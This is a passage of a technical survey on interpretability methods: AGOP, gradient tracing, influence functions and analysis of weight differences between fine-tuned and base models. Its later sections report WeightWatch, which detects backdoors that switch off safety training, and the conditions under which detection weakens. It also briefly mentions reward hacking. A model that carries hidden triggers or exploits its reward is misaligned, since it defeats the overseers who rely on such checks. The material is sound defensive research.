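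For a nonlinear network, there may be no power of the AGOP that is proportional to WᵀW. Tansley and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the positive part of x₁ plus the positive part of x₂, with one neuron for each. WᵀW is the identity matrix. If positive and negative inputs are equally common, the AGOP has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), and no power of it is proportional to the identity. Yet the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices is exactly 1, because each entry of the AGOP equals 0.25 plus a quarter of the corresponding entry of WᵀW. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this measure, so their high correlations do not rule out failures of this kind.

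The AGOP can also miss a rare but important skill. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ on data in which nearly every input was (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, so they dominate the AGOP. But the weights mostly encoded x₃x₄, whose coefficient is 50 times larger, so the cosine similarity between the AGOP and WᵀW was below 0.068.

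Boix-Adsera and colleagues propose a replacement that follows from the gradient itself. When training with weight decay λ has converged, the average gradient of the loss and the decay cancel, so λW = −(1/n) Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (Wᵀδᵢ)xᵢᵀ,

where Wᵀδᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's input. In the counterexample, the two sides had a similarity of 0.994. But the relation is guaranteed only at convergence. In image classifiers, the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply near the end, so the formula is a poor way to follow features as they form.

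An input with a large AGOP entry doesn't necessarily affect the prediction much either. For example, adding 0.01 sin(10,000x₁) to the function x₂ changes the output by at most 0.01, but the slope in x₁ reaches 100. The average squared slope is therefore about 5,000 for x₁, compared with 1 for x₂.

### Grokking without a neural network

To test whether the AGOP can produce features as well as describe them, Radhakrishnan and colleagues built it into the recursive feature machine. This algorithm starts from a kernel machine, which predicts an output from a new input's similarity to the training examples and normally learns no features. It repeats three steps:

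1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data.
2. Compute its AGOP.
3. Use the AGOP, or a power of it, to rescale the inputs, so that directions with more effect on the output count more towards similarity.

If the AGOP is diag(9, 0), as in the two-input model, inputs that differ only in the second coordinate become identical. On the 121 tabular tasks, the kernel averaged 85.37% accuracy with the feature step and 83.76% without it.

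In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) applied the algorithm to arithmetic modulo 61. It fitted the training data perfectly at every iteration. For about eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss hardly moved. Accuracy then climbed quickly to 100%, which shows that grokking can occur without a neural network or gradient descent.

The AGOP changed steadily during the apparent plateau. For addition, the part of the matrix that links the two numbers developed stripes, with each row a copy of the previous one shifted by one place. Mallinar and colleagues measured this with two "hidden progress measures". Circulant deviation is how much the entries vary along the stripes, and it is zero for a perfect pattern. AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and the final one. Both improved almost linearly from the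 start. In neural networks trained on the same tasks, they improved for five to ten epochs before the test loss did.

Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure could have been used as a forecast. Computing AGOP alignment requires the finished model, and the alignment ends at 1 regardless of what that model has learned. Computing circulant deviation requires knowing the pattern to look for. For multiplication, the researchers could see the stripes only after reordering the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which Xu also had to do.

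They did show that the pattern matters. When they transformed the inputs with a random striped matrix, an ordinary kernel machine learned the arithmetic without any feature steps. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs with transformed inputs, but not within 3,000 epochs with the original ones. The final AGOP is only one of many striped matrices that work. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP with their own formula, they got different striped matrices and the same perfect accuracy.

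### Labels and cost

Neither matrix labels the features it finds. The AGOP comes closest when the input coordinates already have meanings, as pixels or table columns do. In deeper layers, its eigenvectors are directions in activation space that still need interpretation. The eNTK gives a ranked list of examples, from which a person can identify a feature if the pattern is familiar. Confirming a match, or separating eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues, requires a candidate feature or some knowledge of the data's structure. Like singular vectors, the eigenvectors of both matrices can also mix overlapping features, a problem that sparse dictionaries are designed to avoid.

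The eNTK grows with the square of the number of examples. For all 841 input pairs and 29 outputs of Lin's addition network, the full matrix has about 595 million entries. In larger models, the main problem is storing the gradients. For one output of a 270-million-weight model, the gradients for 1,000 texts take up about 1.1 terabytes at four bytes per number. The Lanczos method finds the leading eigenvectors without storing the gradients, but it needs many matrix–vector products, each requiring another pass through all the examples.

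The size of the AGOP depends only on the number of inputs to the layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs about 17 million entries, and a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, which has 27,648 inputs, needs about 764 million. Computing the AGOP takes one backward pass for each output of each example. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, so in practice a researcher would have to select a few outputs or estimate the total from random combinations of them.

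## Tracing weight updates to training examples

The eNTK estimates how training on one example would change the output for another. A record of the weight updates shows how each example actually changed the weights. Researchers can use this record to find the text that caused a sharp change in a weight, or to rank the examples that contributed to a prediction.

### A record of every example's update

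In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained small three-layer language models on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and saved every weight update. At first they saved one update per batch, but they found no relationship between the weights that changed and the text in the batch. A batch update is an average over many passages, which obscures the effect of each one.

They therefore computed a separate gradient for each passage. Under plain gradient descent, the update from a batch of n passages is

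Δθ = −(η/n) Σⱼ gⱼ,

where gⱼ is the gradient for passage j, so each passage's share of the update is exactly −(η/n)gⱼ. The run produced 292,000 of these shares, which took up 882 gigabytes.

At each training step, the researchers kept only the 1,000 largest weight changes, or about 0.13% of the weights. They then listed the passages that had sharply changed each weight and looked for words that were unusually common in them. Ranking the words by count put "the" and the comma at the top. Ranking them by their frequency relative to the whole training set favoured words that had occurred only three or four times. Excluding both very common and very rare words gave better results. For one weight, the top words were then "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer". "Slam" was ten times as frequent in that weight's passages as in the training set.

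Weights that stood out in this way often came from the same column of a weight matrix. All the gradients in column j of the outer product δxᵀ share the factor xⱼ, the output of one neuron, so they tend to be large together. The researchers therefore combined the passages for each neuron. To test the resulting words, they set the neuron's weights to zero and checked whether the model's next-word predictions changed.

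### What removing the neurons showed

| Neuron | Words flagged in advance | Effect of removing the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 96, last layer | "war", "song", "road" | 56% of 232 predictions involving "war" changed |
| 181, last layer | "number" | 75% of 24 predictions involving "number" changed |
| 78, last layer | "season", "league", "game" | 13.8% of 130 predictions involving "season" changed |
| 173, last layer | Many unrelated words | Predictions changed for 28 words, 18 of them flagged |
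| 156, first layer | "american", digits and others | Predictions changed for 330 words, only 8 of them flagged |

A prediction "involves" a word if the model predicted that word before or after the researchers removed the neuron. In the published examples for the "war" neuron, the model predicted "war" only after the removal. The neuron had apparently been suppressing the word, which the list of flagged words could not have shown. The method also missed some words that the neuron affected. For example, removing the neuron changed 57% of the 74 predictions involving "film".

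The result for the sports neuron is weaker than it looks. Removing the neuron changed predictions involving "forces" just as often as those involving "season", although "forces" has little to do with sport and the method had not flagged it. The removal may simply disturb about one in seven predictions for many words.

The researchers linked 23 neurons to specific words, about 1.9% of the neurons in the MLP layers. None of the 23 was in the first two layers. The researchers could not connect updates in the attention heads to anything the heads did.

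They then checked whether activations alone would have been enough to find the "war" neuron. When they ranked the neurons in its layer by average activation on "war", it was near neither the top nor the bottom, so this ranking would have missed a neuron that the updates revealed. But average activation is a weak baseline, because it ignores the neuron's outgoing weights. The model has only about 1,200 MLP neurons, so a researcher could instead remove each one in turn and measure the effect on "war", without any record of training.

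The method is also likely to miss features that are spread over many neurons. Suppose a feature's direction has equal components along all 200 neurons in a layer. To move the activation by 1 in that direction, each neuron has to change by only 1/√200, or about 0.07, whereas a single neuron dedicated to the feature would have to change by 1. Keeping only the largest shifts would therefore favour single-neuron features. The researchers recognised this problem, but solving it would require knowing which directions to check.

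### Reading one gradient in words

Finding those words required comparing many passages, but a single gradient can also be translated into words. Katz and colleagues did this for the "Lionel Messi plays for" example using the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Another of their prompts was "Obama grew up in", with "Paris" as the answer to learn. Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.6, "London" 0.3 and "Paris" 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to each token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 for the correct answer, so the slopes are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9. Backpropagation uses these slopes as weights in a sum of the three tokens' vectors, where "Paris" has the largest weight in size and the only negative one. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so it pushes the model towards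 "Paris". The tokens with the lowest scores in the error signal therefore show what the model is being taught.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, the error signals for this prompt decoded to "Paris" in most layers. Some decoded to related words, such as "Macron", but the signals in the lower layers were harder to interpret. In a larger GPT-2, Katz and colleagues found that most tokens in a prompt hardly contributed to the MLP updates. The main contributions came from the subject's tokens in the first layers and from the last token in somewhat later layers, so anyone interpreting the updates can concentrate on a few vectors.

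The researchers tested this account by skipping backpropagation and adding the outer product of the layer's input and the vector for the new answer directly to one MLP matrix. On 1,000 prompts, this changed the model's answer about as reliably as the leading editing methods, but it carried over to paraphrases less well than the best of them. Their analysis covers single updates with plain gradient descent. It shows what one step pushes the model towards, but not whether the change survives later training.

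### SVD of a whole run's gradients

*Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates* proposes combining all of a run's gradients into one matrix, with a column for each step. SVD then pairs each direction in weight space with a time course, which gives the strength of that direction at every step. If the network learned an ability early, the direction for that ability should be strongest in the early steps, and the batches from those steps would be the place to look for the responsible examples. Xu's update spectra apply the same mathematics to a short moving window.

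The post tests the idea only on a digit classifier trained for about 2,000 steps. The full decomposition crashed the author's computer, so the author sampled 400 gradients at a time. On average, 92.5 singular values were at least a tenth as large as the largest. The author considers this surprisingly low compared with a maximum of 2,000, but a matrix with 400 columns can have at most 400 nonzero singular values. Still, directions from about 300 sampled steps approximated the other gradients well.

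Even a low count would not show that the directions are meaningful. One commenter imagined 1,000 perpendicular updates, with the nth having length 1/n. These updates have nothing in common, but only the first ten pass the threshold, because the later ones are too small. Scaling all the gradients to the same length would avoid this problem.

The post describes plans for a more direct test with an agent that had learned to go to the corner of a maze and to pick up nearby cheese. The test would use the time courses to find the weights for each ability, then remove one ability and keep the other. The post contains no results from this test.

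Another commenter applied SVD to 400 checkpoints of a network that learned modular addition. Only five singular values passed the threshold. The first component seemed to represent memorisation, because subtracting it improved generalisation. The other four were hard to interpret, even though researchers already knew the algorithm the network used.

A few dominant components are also weak evidence of structure in a matrix of weights instead of gradients. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the weight trajectories of three image classifiers resembled a random walk with drift. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) uses a sparse decomposition of training gradients instead of SVD, so the directions don't have to be perpendicular.

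### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a prediction and work back to the training examples. Suppose a training step uses only example z. Any change in the loss on a test example z′ during that step is then due to z, and for a small step it is approximately

L(θₜ, z′) − L(θₜ₊₁, z′) ≈ ηₜ ∇L(θₜ, z′) · ∇L(θₜ, z).

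Adding this up over every step that used z gives z's TracIn score. The score is positive if training on z lowered the loss on z′ and negative if it raised the loss. TracIn divides a change in the loss among the training examples, whereas Loss Change Allocation divides it among the weights.

Replaying every step is usually impractical, so the common version uses a few saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(θᵢ, z) · ∇L(θᵢ, z′).

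For example, suppose the gradients for z and z′ are (2, 1) and (3, 0) at one checkpoint, and (1, 2) and (1, −1) at the next. Their dot products are 6 and −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

In a small digit classifier, estimates from the step-by-step formula correlated with the actual changes in loss at 0.978. The checkpoint version is less exact because it assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints. Both versions assume plain gradient descent, which can be a serious error for models trained with AdamW, as the GPT-2 retraining tests in the first section showed.

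The best-known result for TracIn is on finding mislabelled data. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the images in the CIFAR-10 training set a wrong label, then ranked all the images by self-influence, the TracIn score of an example on itself. The first 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% in the first 20% of the rankings from influence functions and another method.

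This is weak evidence that TracIn can link one example to another. The dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so self-influence only measures how large an example's gradients are. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) confirmed this in a similar test at a single checkpoint, where self-influence and gradient norm both scored 0.7948 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Large gradients also distort TracIn's comparisons between different examples, because outliers can seem influential for almost every prediction (*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, 2024). Dividing by the gradients' lengths reduces this effect, but then the scores no longer add up to the change in loss.

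Individual checkpoints are more useful for finding when a change happened, because adding them together hides the differences between them. In the CIFAR-10 test, more mislabelled deer and frogs ranked near the top at the 30th checkpoint, while more trucks did at the 150th. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the network learned the classes at different times.

### Influence functions at the final weights

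Influence functions estimate what would happen if an example counted slightly more and training settled at a new minimum. If the weight on z rises by a small amount ε, the minimum moves by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z), where H is the Hessian of the training loss. The loss on z′ therefore changes at the rate

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here a negative value means that z helps. In a model with one weight, a gradient of 2 and a curvature of 4 shift the weight by −0.5ε. A curvature of 40 would shift it by a tenth as much, because moving the weight would raise the loss on the other examples more steeply.

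TracIn and influence functions can disagree even when both are exact. Suppose a model with one weight w, starting at 0, trains on two identical examples with loss ½(w − 1)². Training moves w to 1 and lowers the loss on each example from 0.5 to 0. With small steps, TracIn credits each copy with half of this reduction, 0.25. The influence function gives both copies zero, because training on either copy alone would still bring w to 1. TracIn is therefore better suited to finding which examples moved the weights, and influence functions to predicting what would change if an example were missing.

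Influence functions need only the final weights, but they assume that training has reached a minimum where H is invertible. Large networks rarely meet either condition, so researchers add a small damping constant to H. They also approximate H layer by layer, often with EK-FAC, which uses the separate covariances of each layer's inputs and error signals.

### Influence that changes during training

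A training example can help a network at one stage of training and hurt it at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies this with the Bayesian influence function, which is minus the covariance between the losses on two examples over weights sampled near a checkpoint. Computing it doesn't require the Hessian and uses the same kind of sampling as the local learning coefficient.

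Influence, measured as the covariance between two examples' losses across sampled weights, is predicted to often peak during a transition from one solution to another. Suppose a share p of the sampled weights belongs to the new solution and the rest to the old one, and the new solution lowers the loss on both examples by 1. The difference between the solutions then adds p(1 − p) to the covariance. This is 0.25 when the samples are evenly divided, but only 0.09 when 90% belong to one solution.

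Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on a small linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow". When it moved on to telling mammals from birds, training on "dog" hurt its performance on "sparrow". Retraining the network without "dog" produced a similar pattern. The researchers also removed examples for short periods, and the loss changed most when the removal was at the predicted peak.

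In Pythia models, the influence between tokens that complete a repeated pattern began to grow around step 128 and peaked about 30,000 steps later. This matched an earlier study's findings on when the induction circuit grew and declined. The influence between opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, was helpful very early in training and then became harmful. In a separate small language model, Lee and colleagues temporarily gave repeated patterns extra weight. Induction heads formed faster when the extra weight came as the circuit began to form than when it came earlier.

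If an example's effect on a loss changes sign during training, a method that reports only a total can hide it. For example, if an example lowers a loss by 0.3 in one stage and raises it by 0.3 in another, its TracIn score is zero, which is the correct total but shows neither effect. The scores from individual checkpoints can show both, so they are worth keeping when using TracIn to study when features form.

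### From an attention head to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted influence functions to a single component. They replaced the test loss with a score f for how well the component does its job, and used only that component's weights:

I(z) = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

For an induction head, f measures how strongly the head promotes the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. A positive I(z) means training on z should strengthen the head.

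The scores were tested by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights over the period when induction heads form. Removing the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the data, slowed the formation of these heads, and duplicating those examples sped it up. Removing or duplicating randomly chosen examples had little effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and strings of apparent nonsense.

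The influential examples occurred evenly throughout the data rather than acting as a rare trigger. The heads still developed when the researchers blocked the gradients from 95% of the examples. Models with and without the influential examples eventually reached similar head scores, so these examples mainly affected how fast the heads formed.

This is compatible with the changing influence that Lee and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues took influential examples from earlier or later in the data and used them during the formation period, and the examples worked there too. Useful text was available throughout training, but its effect could still depend on when the model saw it.

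The method requires a known component and a way to score its function, so it can trace where a feature came from but cannot discover new ones. It also counts only direct effects on the component's own weights, so it may give too low a score to an example that helps an induction head by improving an earlier head that feeds into it. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does not require a component to be chosen in advance. It traces data to a learned set of rules that describes the model's behaviour in terms of sparse autoencoder features.

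### Recording gradients in larger models

Like the 2023 experiment, Traceprop records each example's gradient during training, but it compresses the gradient first. For a layer with error signal δ and input x, it multiplies each vector by a small random matrix and stores the outer product of the results. Dot products between the stored gradients are correct on average, so Traceprop can use them to rank examples. But the random mixing hides which weights moved, so the compressed record could not have revealed the "war" neuron.

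Nautival tested Traceprop on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Recording increased training time by 2.6% for a model with 1 billion weights and by 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion.

To test the scores, Nautival used them to predict how models trained on random subsets of the data would behave. For a small transformer trained from scratch, the predictions correlated at 0.64 with the results of retraining. For a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million weights, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, no method did better than about 0.07, which was indistinguishable from noise. Nautival's explanation is that a pretrained model relies on features it already has and hardly depends on any single fine-tuning example. If so, even a complete record of the gradients would not identify one example as the source of a behaviour.

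## Reading the difference between two sets of weights

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model rarely gets the gradients, checkpoints or training data that the methods described so far depend on. The only record of training is then the weight difference ΔW between the fine-tuned model and its base model. This situation is common. Zhong and Raghunathan report that by July 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-2 7B alone.

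The two models must have the same architecture and keep their neurons in the same order. A dishonest publisher could shuffle the neurons to make the subtraction meaningless, but the huge difference would reveal the shuffling. The base must also be the model the fine-tuning started from. If someone fine-tunes a chat model and we subtract the original pretrained model, ΔW will also include the changes from chat training.

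### Size, rank and the share of weights changed

The simplest measure is the relative norm, ‖ΔW‖/‖W_base‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Comparing it across layers shows where the weights moved most. Another measure is the share of weights that stayed the same. A third is the rank, the number of singular values above zero, but it says little because even rounding errors can give a matrix full rank. The stable rank is more informative:

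‖ΔW‖² / σ₁².

The stable rank equals 1 if a single direction contains the whole update and k if k directions share it equally. For the earlier example diag(1.0, 0.3), the rank is 2 and the stable rank is 1.09.

In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) computed these measures for three models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight base. One learned to imitate fixed example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Another wrote its own answers and was rewarded when they were correct (reinforcement learning). The third also wrote its own answers, and a teacher model gave feedback on every token (on-policy distillation).

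| Training method | Relative norm | Weights unchanged | Stable rank (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.828% | 26.6% | 46.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.073% | 77.9% | 16.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.049% | 83.0% | 9.2 |

These numbers measure how much a model changed but not what it learned. The updates diag(1.0, 0.3) and diag(0.3, 1.0) have the same norm, rank, stable rank and number of changed weights, although one mainly teaches the model association A and the other association B. The numbers may not locate the change either. In the model trained by on-policy distillation, every layer had changed a little, and no type of matrix consistently changed most.

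### Why reinforcement learning seems to change so few weights

If training changed only a few weights, a list of them might show where the new ability is. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after training and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. Almost every matrix had a similar proportion of changed weights, and the updates it checked had over 99% of the maximum possible rank.

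Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Published models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet the rounded values of about 99% did not change. A weight w has to move by roughly |w|/256 before its rounded value changes. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, Adam moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so a weight of 0.02 needs about 26 steps in the same direction. The training program keeps a more precise copy in which these small steps add up, but the published model contains only the rounded values.

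The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by 10% and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used a threshold proportional to each weight. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. For the reinforcement-learning model in the table above, they found 54% unchanged, compared with 78% under the fixed threshold. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

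Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because different runs from the same base model change many of the same weights. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of weights that changed in both, divided by the number that changed in at least one. Across five runs, the average overlap in one attention matrix was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Rounding could still cause part of this overlap, since in every run changes to small weights are less likely to be rounded away.

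The list of changed weights is weak evidence of where an ability is located in a network. Yu and colleagues repeated on-policy distillation, training only the weights that had changed the first time. Accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at 35.1%, almost the same as the 35.5% from training every weight. But training an equally large random set of weights reached 32.9%. The base model averaged 26.8% in another of their tests, so training the random set achieved roughly 70% of the gain.

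Sparsity doesn't reliably reveal the training method either. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists one model that kept 60% of its weights unchanged through supervised fine-tuning and another that kept only 47% unchanged through reinforcement learning.

### Task arithmetic

Early evidence that a weight difference carries behaviour came from task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023. They treated the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base as a vector that can be scaled and added:

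θ = θ_base + αΔθ.

Setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, a smaller positive value gives a weaker version of the change, and a negative value pushes the model the other way. According to Zhong and Raghunathan, this could add abilities to image models or remove them. Researchers later added the difference from instruction tuning to another model with the same architecture, which transferred the new behaviour. A later section uses such transfers as a test.

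For a single linear layer, the arithmetic is exact because the output for an input x changes by αΔWx. With α = 0.5, the two-by-two layer learns both of its associations at half strength. In a deep network, the arithmetic is only approximate because later layers respond nonlinearly to the changed outputs.

Adding two weight differences can reduce a model's accuracy. Wu and colleagues merged two models that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, and each of the several standard methods they tried reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems. Merging two models from supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy, but those models started out weaker and had more room to improve.

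The updates from reinforcement learning were also nearly perpendicular in almost every layer, even though both models in each pair had trained on mathematics. Two models can therefore learn similar skills even when their weight differences don't point in similar directions. Together with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, this suggests that separate runs can change many of the same weights in unrelated ways.

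### What the strongest directions contain

Task arithmetic uses the whole difference between the two sets of weights. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest singular direction of each matrix's update and scaled it up to the norm of the full update. For models trained with reinforcement learning, the reduced versions kept an average of 99% of the full models' accuracy on reasoning tests. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more directions.

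That 99% is a share of the final accuracy, not of the improvement. If training raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, a reduced model with 79.2% accuracy would score 99% on this measure but keep only 92% of the gain. The base model, with none of the gain, would score 87.5%.

The rescaling also complicates the result. It multiplies the strongest direction by the square root of the stable rank, or by 4 if the stable rank is 16. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* that the strongest direction contains only a small part of the update and would have too little effect without this amplification. When they kept only that direction, safety test scores fell by about four points in four of five models, and general knowledge scores fell in the same four. They conclude that the weaker directions preserve these abilities, but amplifying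 the strongest direction may have caused some of the decline.

The same doubt applies to a contrast reported by Yu and colleagues, who kept only the strongest 1% of each update's directions and rescaled them. The model from on-policy distillation lost none of its improvement on a mathematics competition, but the one from supervised fine-tuning fell from 38.3% to 1.7%, below the base model's 29.2%. However, the update from supervised fine-tuning was 17 times as large and less concentrated, so rescaling amplified its leading directions more. The collapse therefore doesn't prove that the ability was in the discarded directions.

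Still, the leading directions are a reasonable place to look for changes in behaviour. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found that these directions drifted more during training in a model that learned to exploit flaws in its reward than in one that did not.

### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses the leading directions to monitor a fine-tuned model. It examines two matrices in each layer, the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection matrix. Both write directly to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The output directions uᵢ in the SVD of ΔW therefore show how fine-tuning changed what the layer writes. The method has four steps:

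1. Compute ΔW for both matrices in each layer and take its SVD.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activation of any token.
4. Flag any new input that goes outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01, and inspect it.

Cosine similarity ignores the size of the activation. If ordinary tokens have stayed between −0.10 and 0.15 along some direction, a token at 0.40 triggers a flag.

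The false alarm rate falls as the model handles more conversations. Suppose a new input comes from the same source as n − 1 earlier ones. Each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest value along a direction, so the new one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, that is 4%. The measured rates were lower, probably because one unusual input often sets new highs or lows along several directions at once.

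Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors that switched off their safety training, and on models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic.

| Models | Relevant completions flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added with LoRA, four models | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor added with LoRA, any of three triggers | 66.67% | 0.24% |
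| Backdoors from full fine-tuning, one trigger or a required pair | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Backdoors from full fine-tuning, either of two triggers | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning of harmful content | 95.42% | 0.90% |

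The backdoor with the 66.67% detection rate had "2024" and "OpenAI" among its triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that these words were common in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the normal ranges. When they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, the share of prompts flagged before the model replied rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only to 69.70%, so common trigger words explain little of the final shortfall.

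Detection also depended on how the backdoor was trained. In an earlier version of the experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan used a lower-quality dataset that left the models incoherent. WeightWatch flagged only 56% of these models' completions when the backdoor required two triggers together. It flagged 100% after the researchers rebuilt the dataset and retrained the models.

In the checkpoints from full fine-tuning, the backdoors began to work around step 250, but WeightWatch already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100 in all six models with a single trigger or a required pair. The weight difference may reveal a backdoor before the model acts on it, or WeightWatch could be flagging the prompts because they contain odd words such as "BadMagic". Testing the same words on a model fine-tuned without a backdoor would help separate these explanations.

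The direction of a change was more useful than its size. For the five models from poisoned reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan also measured how much each prompt's activations differed between the base and fine-tuned models. Flagging the largest differences caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. Safety training also changes activations substantially, and size alone can't separate those changes from the backdoor's.

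### How SVD mixes features

A direction can be good enough to trigger a warning even if it doesn't correspond to a single feature. A small example shows that singular vectors can mix overlapping features.

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a layer two equally strong associations. Association A turns the input a = (1, 0) into an output along a, and association B does the same for b = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity between a and b is 0.6. The weight difference is

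ΔW = aaᵀ + bbᵀ, with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).

Its singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, and its singular vectors are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). The first vector lies halfway between a and b, and the second points along their difference, so neither matches A or B.

If B has a strength of only 0.3, the first singular vector becomes (0.99, 0.15), which is close to a and so recovers the strong feature almost exactly. But the second has to be perpendicular to the first, which distorts the weak feature and leaves a cosine similarity with b of only 0.70.

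If two features have equal strengths, SVD may not recover them even when they don't overlap. If A uses (1, 0) and B uses (0, 1), both with strength 1, then ΔW is the identity matrix. The pair (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) is then just as valid an SVD as the original pair, so which pair you get depends on the software. Nearly equal strengths are almost as bad, because small changes to ΔW can rotate the singular vectors a lot. With strengths of 1.0 and 0.98, adding 0.01 to each off-diagonal entry rotates them by 22.5 degrees, compared with less than one degree when the strengths are 1.0 and 0.3.

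Real updates often have closely spaced singular values. In models trained by reinforcement learning, Ye and colleagues found one large singular value, followed by others that fell quickly at first and then declined slowly. Singular directions far down the list may therefore be arbitrary mixtures of their neighbours.

WeightWatch can tolerate some mixing because an unusual value along just one direction is enough for it to flag an input. In the first example, the input for A has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the first singular vector and 0.45 with the second, and either value might trigger a flag. But someone trying to name the directions would find both A and B in each.

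### Auditing three chat models

Zhong and Raghunathan tried to name the directions in three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest cosine similarity to each direction. They then had a language model summarise ten conversations from each end in at most ten words, and counted keywords in the summaries.

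The labels suggested that the three models were fine-tuned with different priorities. Words for mathematics or formulas appeared for 5.3% of Llama's directions, 2.1% of Qwen's and 1.5% of OLMo's. Emoji appeared for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

Some of this matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts that invited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The labels had correctly distinguished Qwen from the other two, but they did not indicate the large gap between OLMo and Llama. The test also covered only the chat models, and showing that fine-tuning caused the difference would require testing their base models too.

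OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the labels with what the model was trained on. They sampled 3,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning data and its preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one.

| Topic | Share of sampled examples | Matching directions in OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.47–1.13% | 16 |
| Mathematical problem solving | 4.84–7.74% | 15 |
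| Midjourney | 0.10–0.13% | 3 |
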